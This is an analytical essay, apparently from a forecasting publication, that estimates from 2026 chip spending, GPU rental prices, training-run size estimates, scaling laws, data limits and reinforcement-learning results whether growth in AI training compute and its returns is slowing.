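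Analysts don't expect spending to follow this path. In July, the consensus that FactSet (2026) collected was more than $690 billion for 2026 and more than $900 billion for 2028. That is growth of about 14 percent a year, enough for only 1.7× in computing power, and it would be a strong warning if such forecasts were any good. They haven't been. Khaleej Times' *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (2026) reports that the consensus for 2026 itself rose from $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July. The direction of revisions is probably more useful than the level, and a downward revision for 2027 would be a new event. (These totals cover all capital spending, including Amazon's warehouses.)

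### Plans that companies can leave

Announced compute plans are weaker evidence than purchases, because the contracts often have exits. Anthropic's deal to rent the Colossus sites from SpaceX, which has absorbed xAI, was worth nearly $45 billion in May 2026 (HotHardware, *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO*, 2026). By November the deal had grown to as much as $120.5 billion, with payments of $3.1 billion a month (Sen, *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*). But from early 2027 the agreement can be ended with 90 days' notice, so from then on only about three months of payments, or $9 billion, are guaranteed at any time.

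An Anthropic executive told analysts in November that the company's rental of computing capacity from SpaceX wouldn't continue beyond mid-2027, according to IT之家's *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商* (2026). Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, replied that Anthropic would very probably rent much more. SpaceX's plan for 2027 includes $390 billion of computing-related capital spending. Musk said the company had secured $40 billion of debt for chips and data centers, which would cover about a tenth of that.

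OpenAI's plans have kept growing, but financing them has become harder. It delayed its stock market listing, and World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失* relays a *Financial Times* report that it struggled to raise money even after lowering its target from $30 billion to $20 billion. Nvidia has provided $105 billion of credit support for a campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI under 20-year leases. A guarantee this large makes chip sales a less independent indicator, because Nvidia carries part of the risk that its customers can't pay.

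### Stress among smaller providers

Neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, showed financial strain first. In one week of October 2026, CoreWeave's shares lost almost 25 percent and one of its bonds fell to a distressed price, Hindustan Times reports, citing the *Financial Times*. SB Energy and Firmus, which develop data centers, postponed or shelved their stock market listings. SB Energy needs $174 billion to meet its contracts and has not finished any data centers. Nebius, another neocloud, estimated in September that its planned 5 gigawatts of capacity would cost about $250 billion. It had raised about a fifth of that.

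By late November, insurance against a CoreWeave default cost about 13.14 percent of the debt a year, according to Freedom Bunker's *Causing Sheer Chaos* (2026). This price can be turned into a probability. If lenders would lose 60 percent of their money in a default, the implied risk of default is 13.14 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 22 percent a year. Over five years that gives

$$1 - e^{-0.22 \times 5} \approx 0.67$$

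or about two in three. The true probability is probably lower, because sellers of insurance also charge for bearing the risk.

If CoreWeave defaulted, its creditors would want to rent out its chips, so compute growth would suffer mainly because neoclouds could no longer place some orders. An early sign of this is that Nvidia cut its commitments to neoclouds from $36 billion to $32 billion and made them conditional on the neoclouds finding finance, according to *The Pump Before the Dump* (Waters, 2026), a very pessimistic blog post. But the same post mentions that banks were arranging a $4.5 billion loan to CoreWeave, backed by its chips and a contract with Meta. Lenders still seem willing to finance data centers, but they seem to have become more selective about who rents them. As long as Nvidia has more orders than chips, richer customers can buy the chips that neoclouds can't afford.

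### Is supply short, or is demand falling?

Slower chip sales could mean that suppliers can't make enough or that customers want fewer, and weak demand is much worse news for investment in later years. Chip rental prices help distinguish the two. When supply is short, rents and order backlogs rise, and sellers can insist on long contracts and large deposits. When demand falls, rents drop, tenants try to get rid of capacity and customers cancel orders. Rents can also fall because many new chips arrive at once, so it's necessary to check quantities as well as prices.

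| Rents | Growth in chip sales | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rising | Slowing | Supply limit |
| Rising | On trend or faster | Demand is outrunning supply |
| Falling | On trend or faster | Supply is catching up |
| Falling | Slowing | Demand is weakening |

Taken alone, GPU rents have falsely signaled a slowdown at least twice. *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025) cites an index showing that H100 rents fell 23 percent between September 2024 and June 2025. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) reports that H100 and B200 rents fell to about 23 percent below their January level in early 2026. Chip sales kept growing about 2.5× a year through both declines. Rents also normally fall as chips improve. If new chips offer 1.49 times the performance per dollar each year, an old chip's rent should fall by about a third a year to stay competitive.

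Until October 2026, nearly all the evidence pointed to a shortage. One-year H100 contracts cost 60 percent more than a year earlier, and established providers wanted multi-year contracts with bigger down payments, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) that customers who renewed multi-year rentals of the company's older Hopper chips paid up to twice their original rate. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported that B200 rents in late October were 120 percent higher than in January. Although customers were paying more for chips, neocloud shares were falling at the time and investors were worried about the companies' debts.

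The AI computing market loosened in November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天* relays details from that report, including a trading event where 59 percent of participants wanted to sell computing contracts and 23 percent wanted to buy. The B300 figures below come from The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026).

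| Rental price | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B300, Liquid Compute index, over a year | $4.55 an hour | $7.19 | +58% |
| B300, same index, since the end of October | $7.72 | $7.19 | −7% |
| B200, Ornn index, November 8–24 | not given | not given | −8.8% |
| SpaceX's small Blackwell clusters | $15–15.50 | $10–12 | −20% to −35% |
| Multi-year rentals of some advanced chips, one buyer's account | not given | not given | −30% to −40% |

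GPU rental price indexes can differ widely on the price of the same chip, so only changes within one index mean much. In the last week of November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) listed the B300 at $10.85 an hour, about 50 percent above Liquid Compute's figure.

Part of the November fall has a political cause. A new US rule restricted chip shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and the government announced wider limits on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips. Data centers that had counted on Chinese tenants began offering their capacity to American ones. The restrictions reduce permitted demand, but the chips still exist, and US developers can now rent them for less. SpaceX's price cut also looks less dramatic when compared with what its large customers paid. CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026) reports New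 Street Research's view that the cut brings small customers closer to the rates Anthropic and Google already paid.

Musk claims that rents are still rising for large clusters suited to training and falling only for clusters of fewer than about 5,000 chips. If true, that would matter more for frontier training than any index of small rentals. But he is selling the large clusters, and SpaceX is reportedly offering a block of about 50,000 H200s for around $5 per chip-hour, below Ornn's transaction price of $6.53.

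There is also some evidence of weaker demand. Kress said that the price of tokens had fallen nearly 60 percent since May, so customers would have to use 2.5 times as many for AI companies' revenue to hold steady. World Journal, relaying TechCrunch, reports that in two sets of spending data, usage hasn't kept up with falling prices, and that some AI companies are reselling capacity they regret renting. The steep cuts in multi-year rents are the most worrying sign because those rents reflect what buyers expect for years ahead, but the evidence for them comes from a handful of private deals. A futures market would make such expectations public, but Newcomer's *Compute Crunch* reports that regulators haven't yet approved one and that the exchange CME has missed its planned October start.

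The test currently gives the third row of the table. Rents have slipped since October, but Nvidia's sales are growing faster than the trend, and the company raised its growth forecast for next year from about 70 to 75 percent. Goldman Sachs' European industrials desk already expects an "air pocket" in data center orders during 2027, so the fourth row could come next. A fall in rents of well over 23 percent on a single index would be unusual once new tenants have taken the Asian capacity. Falling demand would be the best explanation if Nvidia also cut its forecast, but if it kept the forecast, the fall would mostly mean cheaper compute for frontier developers.

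## Can outsiders tell whether larger training runs are still being made and still paying off?

Cheaper chips speed up AI progress only if developers use them for larger training runs and those runs still produce better models. Outsiders can't tell whether either is happening from chip sales or rental prices. Developers know, but they publish very little about the size of their runs and even less about how much each increase in size improved their models.

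### Sizing an undisclosed run

When a company discloses nothing, Epoch AI looks for evidence about its chips. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, it estimated a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s from an outside estimate and satellite images of Microsoft's site in Goodyear, Arizona. It judged that the run probably began in May 2024 and ended in September, lasting between 90 and 165 days. At 40 percent of peak speed, these ranges give a total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ to 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

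Without evidence about the chips, outsiders have to estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of models with known compute, then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the new model's score. By January 2025 it had estimated the compute of 11 models this way, including GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The method is circular, and it also has a bias that would hide a slowdown. Better training methods raise scores without extra compute, so a curve fitted to older models overestimates a new model's compute. If training methods become 3× more efficient each year and the curve is a year out of date, the estimate will be about three times too high.

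Many AI models have no estimate of their training compute. Only 44 of the 70 or so notable base models from 2023 have one, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). The missing estimates matter most for the most capable models. Epoch AI's *Publications* page shows that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in November 2026, but the largest training run with a published estimate still seems to be Grok 4's, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025.

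Even if developers disclosed everything, people could disagree about what to count. Epoch AI counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations alike, although an H100 can do about twice as many 8-bit operations in the same time. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit can therefore roughly double its measured training compute with the same chips in the same time. That difference is as large as the entire shortfall that a compute slowdown causes in its first year. When a large model generates synthetic training data for a smaller one, it also isn't obvious whether the smaller model's total should include the compute that went into the larger one.

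Governments have a reason to ask for training compute figures, since the EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that may pose systemic risks. Outsiders now learn little from knowing that a model is above the threshold, because Grok 4 used about 50 times as much compute. Exact figures would help outside forecasters only if regulators published them.

Counting the models above a higher threshold wouldn't reveal a slowdown either. In 2025 Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. In its conservative scenario, where spending on the largest system levels off at $30 billion, the count still reaches 61 by 2030. The count keeps rising after growth in the largest training runs has slowed, because later models reach a size that used to be exceptional.

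### The dip at GPT-5

GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to larger gains from post-training, the training that follows pretraining, including reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Before September 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The reasoning methods introduced that month improved post-training enough for a model to reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining.

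In a hypothetical example from Epoch AI, a developer spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. With the new methods, the developer could get the same overall result by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, post-training data and time, and Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI scaled up post-training on a smaller model as far as it could and then released it.

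OpenAI's R&D compute budget rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, even as the training compute of its flagship models fell. The company had more compute and was using it differently, so a forecaster who followed only the flagship models might have wrongly concluded that scaling had ended.

There was also reason to expect the dip to end. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it started at 1 percent of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining in eight months, and developers then couldn't increase it much further without making the whole run larger. For this reason, Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

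The prediction seems to have been right. 吕 (2026) reports in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was OpenAI's largest training run so far. OpenAI's dip therefore lasted about 18 months, measured from the release of GPT-4.5.

In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its compute, according to Epoch AI, and GPT-5 was an extreme case. Growth of 5× a year would have made the largest runs about 56 times as big as GPT-4's over that period. The largest models often weren't the best ones, so anyone checking whether runs are still growing has to look at the largest, regardless of who made them or how well they scored.

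### How large was GPT-6 Astra?

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Astra the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, as PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) reports. The chips were Nvidia's Grace Blackwell generation, each worth about 2.5 H100s. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) gives the length of the run as 90 to 120 days, though the origin of that figure is unclear. (It also gives a cost of $500 million to $1 billion, but this is just the length of the run multiplied by a rental price, so it doesn't confirm anything.)

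With 100,000 GPUs at 40 percent of peak, the calculation is

100,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (7.8 to 10.4 million seconds) ≈ 0.8 to 1.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP

This is a rough figure. "More than 100,000" is a minimum, the 40 percent is an assumption, and with 8-bit operations the total could be twice as high. It's still the best that outsiders can do for a leading model of 2026, and it can be set beside OpenAI's earlier runs:

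| Model | Released | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 1.2–5.7 × 10²⁶ |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | probably less than GPT-4.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about 0.8–1.0 × 10²⁷ |

From GPT-4 to Astra, training compute grew about 45-fold in three and a half years, or 3× a year. From GPT-4.5 to Astra, it grew between 1.3× and 3.7× a year, depending on where GPT-4.5's compute falls in its estimated range. The middle of that range gives about 2.2× a year, slightly below the threshold for a compute slowdown. The dip ended, but it isn't clear that OpenAI has returned to 5× a year. If OpenAI trained Astra with 8-bit operations and GPT-4.5 with 16-bit, the middle estimate becomes 3.5× a year.

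Earlier GPT releases had each used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Transformer estimated that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue this pattern. OpenAI seems to have reached that level with Astra, 13 months after GPT-5.

None of this proves that the frontier as a whole has slowed. Epoch AI fits its 5× trend to models from any developer that were among the five largest of their time. Nobody outside the companies knows how large the 2026 runs at Anthropic, Google or SpaceXAI were. Total spending on compute was growing 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI in late 2026, so both could afford to scale up their training runs quickly, but the spending figures don't show whether they did.

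The next large OpenAI run will be a better test. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, has talked of 400,000 GPUs for it but gave no date. Assuming the run lasts as long as Astra's, a release one year after Astra would mean that OpenAI's training compute had grown 4× a year. A release two years after would mean 2× a year, which is a slowdown. The number of chips is the same in both cases, so the release date will be more informative.

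### What the largest site could train

Since outsiders can measure buildings better than training runs, they can at least work out what the largest known site could do. Colossus 2 has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. If one model used all of them for 100 days at 40 percent of peak, it would get

1,500,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 5.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP

If training compute grows 5× a year from Grok 4, it will reach 4.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026, which is almost the same number. The calculation shows only that a run of that size would be possible, so it doesn't establish that training compute is on trend.

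No 100-day run could have used all of Colossus 2 by December, because the site reached its present size only in late November. A run that started in June, when the site had 1.1 million H100-equivalents, could have reached at most 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. SpaceXAI also rents part of the site to Anthropic and needs chips for experiments and for serving its own customers.

A developer can also exceed the bound by training for longer, using 8-bit operations or using more than one cluster. OpenAI had to train GPT 4.5 across several clusters because no single one had enough compute, according to its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, whom Lockwood quotes in *GPT 4.5*.

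The bound becomes more useful when it falls below the trend. Hyperion is due to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, enough for about 1.3 × 10²⁸ operations in 100 days. The trend from Grok 4 reaches 2.8 × 10²⁸ by then, so a developer could stay on trend only by training for about 220 days or adding a second large site. Outsiders would have some chance of noticing either.

### Prices as a clue to size

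A larger model costs more to run because chips must do more arithmetic and read more numbers from memory for every token. A new, expensive tier of model therefore suggests a larger training run. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, which were 15 and 10 times its prices for GPT-4o. Lockwood thinks these prices probably reflect the model's size.

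GPT-4.5's higher price correctly indicated that it took more compute to train than GPT-4o, but greatly overstated how much more. Developers who use compute efficiently increase model size and training text in proportion, so training compute grows with the square of model size. If price were proportional to size, GPT-4.5, at 10 to 15 times the price of GPT-4o, would have taken 100 to 225 times the compute. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4o, it took only 2.5 to 57 times as much.

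Astra is priced far below GPT-4.5 although its training run was larger, so comparing their prices would wrongly suggest that runs had shrunk. Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Newer chips, competition and sparse designs, in which each token uses only part of the model, can all lower prices. Epoch AI also found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year while computing power grew 2.6×, so the cost of serving a model can fall much faster than chip counts suggest.

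Speed is also a poor guide to a model's size. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that in simulations the model took about 40 minutes per task on a test of computer use, compared with 75 minutes for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. This doesn't establish that Astra is smaller, because it also does many tasks with less written reasoning, which saves time at any size. Prices and speeds are most informative when comparing models offered by one company on the same day, since those models at least run on similar chips and the company has similar reasons for its prices.

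### How much a larger run should gain

Suppose outsiders did know that a run was ten times as large as the last one. They would still need to know how much better the model should be. The scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues gives the prediction error $L$ of a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens:

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{411}{D^{0.28}}$$

The 1.69 is error that no amount of training removes, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. If a developer divides a budget of $C$ operations between them in the best way, the formula reduces to

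$$L = 1.69 + k\,C^{-0.154}$$

where $k$ is a constant. Since 10 to the power of −0.154 is about 0.70, every tenfold increase in compute removes 30 percent of the error that remains above 1.69. Starting at GPT-4's scale, this gives:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Removable error left | Total error | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 × 10²⁵ | 0.140 | 1.830 | n/a |
| 2 × 10²⁶ | 0.098 | 1.788 | 0.042 |
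| 2 × 10²⁷ | 0.069 | 1.759 | 0.029 |
| 2 × 10²⁸ | 0.048 | 1.738 | 0.021 |

(Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the constants to much smaller models, so the table shows the shape of the curve and not the error of any real model.)

Each row uses ten times as much compute as the one above and lowers error by less, even though scaling works exactly as predicted. The first tenfold increase lowers total error by only 2.3 percent. The law therefore predicts only a modest improvement from a much larger run, so such a result can't by itself show that returns have stalled. By the same formula, a year of 5× compute growth removes 22 percent of the removable error, and a year of 2.5× growth removes 13 percent.

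### What GPT-4.5 gained

GPT-4.5 disappointed many people and added to the talk of a scaling wall that had begun in the press in 2024. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than the smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. This was a serious failure for the company, but a comparison with a rival's model can't show whether the extra compute produced the improvement a scaling law predicts, because the two companies used different data and methods.

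A better test, in tmychow's blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, uses Meta's Llama 3 models. Meta released eight text-only versions, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, within eight months of 2024. Methods can't have improved much in that time, so the differences between the models mostly reflect compute. The post fits a curve of benchmark performance against pretraining compute, then uses it to predict how much better than GPT-4 a model with ten times the compute should be. GPT-4.5 was on the curve or slightly above it.

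This is decent evidence that the extra compute wasn't wasted, but weaker evidence that returns were normal. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 and GPT-4.5 in 2024, and methods should have improved in between. Epoch AI has used a rate of 3× a year for algorithmic progress, which compounds to a factor of nine over two years. With ten times GPT-4's compute, GPT-4.5 should therefore have gained about as much as a model trained with GPT-4's methods and 90 times its compute. A model that only matched the prediction for a tenfold increase would have fallen well short. The tenfold figure is also uncertain, because Epoch AI's ranges for GPT-4.5 run from 6 to 28 times its central estimate for GPT-4.

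The fairest reading is probably that pretraining still improved models, but reasoning methods had started to yield much larger gains for the same investment. A sensible company would then stop enlarging its pretraining runs for a while, even if the scaling law held perfectly.

### What a real stall would look like

To show that returns had stalled, a developer would train several models of different sizes with the same methods and the same mix of data, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. It would fit a curve to the smaller models' errors, use it to predict the error of the largest, and measure that error on text none of the models had seen. An error clearly higher than predicted would show a stall if a second run repeated it, since a single bad result could come from a botched run.

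The gap would be tiny. If the tenfold step from 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the table reduced the removable error to 0.112 instead of 0.098, the larger run would have gained only as much as a fourfold increase should, and more than half of the compute would have been wasted. Yet total error would be 1.802 instead of 1.788, a difference of less than 1 percent. Developers can measure this internally, but outsiders can't, because benchmark scores vary by more than that for other reasons.

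That leaves families of open models, whose sizes and training data are public. The Llama and Qwen comparison described earlier uses such families to test whether larger runs still pay off, although Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text. These families also usually use far less compute than frontier models, so their larger models could keep improving as expected even if a run 50 times as large gave disappointing results.

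Individual large models are easy to misread. Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute, but Epoch AI notes that it didn't clearly outperform the best models from competing companies. That could mean poor returns to compute or that Meta's methods were worse. Astra, by contrast, scores extremely well, but OpenAI credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", and the public results don't show how much each contributed.

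The companies' own spending decisions may be the best evidence. OpenAI knows how its models compare with its fitted curves, and it went ahead with its largest run after GPT-4.5's poor reception. It would be odd to plan a run with four times as many chips if the last one had fallen far below the curve. But the talk of 400,000 GPUs comes from their seller, and PC Gamer mentions rumours that OpenAI was close to a stock market listing, so both the seller and OpenAI had reasons to sound confident. If OpenAI installed the 400,000 chips and then divided them among several smaller runs, that would be better evidence about returns than any announcement.

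### Running short of text

The most predictable cause of poor returns is a shortage of training text. The problem is worse for sparse (mixture-of-experts) models, which use only a fraction of their many parameters, called the active parameters, to process each token. A sparse model reaches a given error with less compute than a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, but it needs more text.

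Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* estimates how much more. Meta measured about 40 tokens per parameter as the best ratio for the dense Llama 3 405B. A January 2025 paper found that a model with one in eight parameters active needs about three times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model, and a model with one in 32 active needs six times as many. For the sparser design this makes 240 tokens per active parameter. Since compute is about six times the active parameters times the tokens, a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP needs

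$$N = \sqrt{\frac{4 \times 10^{27}}{6 \times 240}} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{12}, \qquad D = 240\,N \approx 4 \times 10^{14}$$

or 400 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, held an estimated 240 trillion before 2023, and that is before anyone removes the junk. Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on 36 trillion tokens, and Meta trained Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion.

Developers can use the same text more than once. A 2023 paper that Nesov cites found that up to about five passes over the data are nearly as good as the same amount of new text, and that passes up to about the fifteenth still help somewhat. Applied to Nesov's cases, this gives:

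| Training compute (FLOP) | Share of parameters active | Tokens needed | One way to supply them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 × 10²⁷ | 1 in 8 | 280 trillion | 46 trillion used 6 times |
| 4 × 10²⁷ | 1 in 32 | 400 trillion | 40 trillion used 10 times |
| 5 × 10²⁸ | 1 in 32 | 1,400 trillion | 100 trillion used 14 times |

By the same formula, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP with one in 32 parameters active needs about 200 trillion tokens, or 40 trillion tokens used five times. If Astra was about that large and that sparse, OpenAI may have been close to the point where repeating data starts to reduce the benefit of further training.

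One commenter on Nesov's post questioned whether he was too optimistic, because the repetition experiments used datasets of less than a trillion tokens. A dataset of 40 trillion tokens may already contain dozens of explanations of the same facts, so a second pass over it might add much less than a second pass over a small one. Nesov replied that ordinary scaling laws already include this effect, since each new batch of text is worth less than the last. He also noted that quality can matter more than novelty. In the 2023 paper, training twice on the better half of a dataset worked better than training once on all of it. With the best ratio of data to model size, error kept falling for up to 60 passes. The paper didn't test the commenter's idea on a large dataset, though that would be easy to do.

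Another reader asked what a model can learn from more text that contains no new ideas. The answer in the thread was that the world contains a huge number of rare things, some of which appear only once in a hundred billion tokens or more. More text gives the model more examples of them. That explains why returns shrink smoothly instead of stopping.

Nesov's figures are much more pessimistic than Epoch AI's 2024 study of physical limits, which estimated that there would be enough data in 2030 for a training run of 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP or more. The study came out before the measurements on sparse models and allowed for data other than text. Nesov also expects developers to turn to video, but according to a commenter, the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks current pretraining methods work well only with text, because a frame of video is much harder to predict than a word. Developers can also choose less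 sparse models, which need less text but more compute for the same result.

The scaling law suggests how a data shortage would first appear. If a developer at GPT-4's scale found no more training tokens and put all additional compute into a larger model, the formula's middle term would keep shrinking, but its last term would not change.

| Increase in compute | Worth as much as this increase with enough text |
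| --- | --- |
| 10-fold | 6-fold |
| 100-fold | 18-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 31-fold |

Even in this extreme case, the first tenfold increase loses less than half its value, a loss outsiders would struggle to notice. By the third tenfold increase, almost all the additional compute is wasted. In a data shortage, outsiders would therefore see slightly disappointing models for a generation or two before it became clear that larger training runs had stopped helping. Developers would see the problem much earlier in their own error measurements, and would probably respond as OpenAI did after GPT-4.5, by moving compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

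## What would weak returns from reinforcement learning look like?

Moving compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning (RL) helps only while RL still improves models. Much of the progress since the first reasoning models has come from RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), so weak returns from it could slow AI progress even if training compute kept growing 5× a year.

### One training step

A step of RLVR starts with a batch of problems whose answers a program can check. In the usual setup of Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, the model writes 16 answers to each of 48 problems, or 768 answers in all. In the simplest version, the program gives a correct answer a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The training software then compares each answer with the others on the same problem:

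advantage of an answer = its reward − average reward for that problem

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. The software adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Then the slightly changed model attempts the next batch.

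If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. RLVR therefore needs problems that the model solves only some of the time, and fewer of these problems remain as it improves. Khatri and colleagues' final recipe permanently drops any problem once the model gets it right at least 90 percent of the time.

Models also learn little from each operation in RLVR. A right-or-wrong grade carries at most one bit of information and may come only after thousands of tokens, while pretraining gives the model feedback on every token. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining.

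### From 1 percent of training to 50 percent

Developers could tolerate this inefficiency because they started with almost no RL compute. If a training run uses 99 units of compute for pretraining and 1 for RL, raising RL to half the total means increasing it 99-fold, to 99 units. Total compute less than doubles, from 100 to 198 units.

That can happen only once. To multiply RL by 99 again while keeping the split even, the developer has to multiply the whole run by 99. At 5× a year this takes almost three years, and in a compute slowdown, at 2.5× a year, it takes five. The earlier estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months applies only to the catch-up period:

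| Period | Time for a tenfold increase in RL compute |
| --- | --- |
| While RL catches up with pretraining | 4 months |
| Afterwards, if total compute grows 5× a year | 17 months |
| Afterwards, if total compute grows 2.5× a year | 30 months |

Even if every tenfold increase in RL compute improved models by the same amount, gains from RL would arrive about four times more slowly once the catch-up ended. A forecaster could easily mistake this slowdown for weak returns, in which each tenfold increase improves models less than before.

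It isn't clear whether the catch-up has ended, or when. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early Chinese reasoning model, used about 100,000 chip-hours for RL, or 3.75 percent of its pretraining compute. They also report that RL compute rose more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to its successor o3, and by a similar factor from Grok 3 to Grok 4. In July 2025, xAI showed a chart that suggested Grok 4's RL had used about as much compute as its pretraining, but the chart had no numbers. Ord thought in October 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hadn't quite reached parity but were probably close.

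### Does RLVR create abilities?

The main reason to expect weak returns is that RLVR may mostly bring out abilities the pretrained model already has. If so, more RL can't go beyond the limits of the pretrained model.

Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. In a hypothetical test with two problems, the pretrained model, usually called the base model, solves one 20 percent of the time and the other 2 percent. After RL, it solves the easier problem 80 percent of the time but never solves the harder one.

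| Attempts (*k*) | Base model's pass@*k* | RL-trained model's pass@*k* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 11% | 40% |
| 10 | 54% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

The trained model is far better for anyone who wants one good answer, but it can no longer solve one of the two problems that the base model can solve.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found roughly this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems at low *k*, but the base models overtook them as *k* rose. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. In a separate experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to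 42.5 percent during RL, while pass@256 fell.

Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern, because a model that makes hundreds of attempts will sometimes reach the right number through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's answers to the hardest problems it had solved. On one benchmark, 24 of 25 problems had at least one answer with valid reasoning, and on a harder benchmark, 5 of 6 did. The samples are small, but guessing doesn't seem to explain the result. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) repeated the comparison on two smaller models and also found that reinforcement learning improved accuracy but not pass@*k* at high *k*.

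Nesov discussed an early version of these results in *Slowdown After 2028*. The two curves crossed between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the benchmark. On each benchmark, the crossing point barely moved when the researchers changed the method, and more training lowered it slightly. Nesov suggested that the base model's score at the crossing point might be a ceiling for any amount of RLVR. He also cited an experiment in which about 1,000 worked solutions were enough to bring ordinary models close to RL-trained ones, which is hard to explain if RL had taught those models much that was new.

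### The replies

Yue and colleagues used fairly short training runs in their tests and left open whether more RLVR would eventually beat the base model. ProRL, another 2025 study, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a mix of reasoning tasks and reported solution strategies beyond those of the base model. According to Khatri and colleagues, that run took 16,000 GPU-hours, which is a lot for academic research but tiny for a frontier developer.

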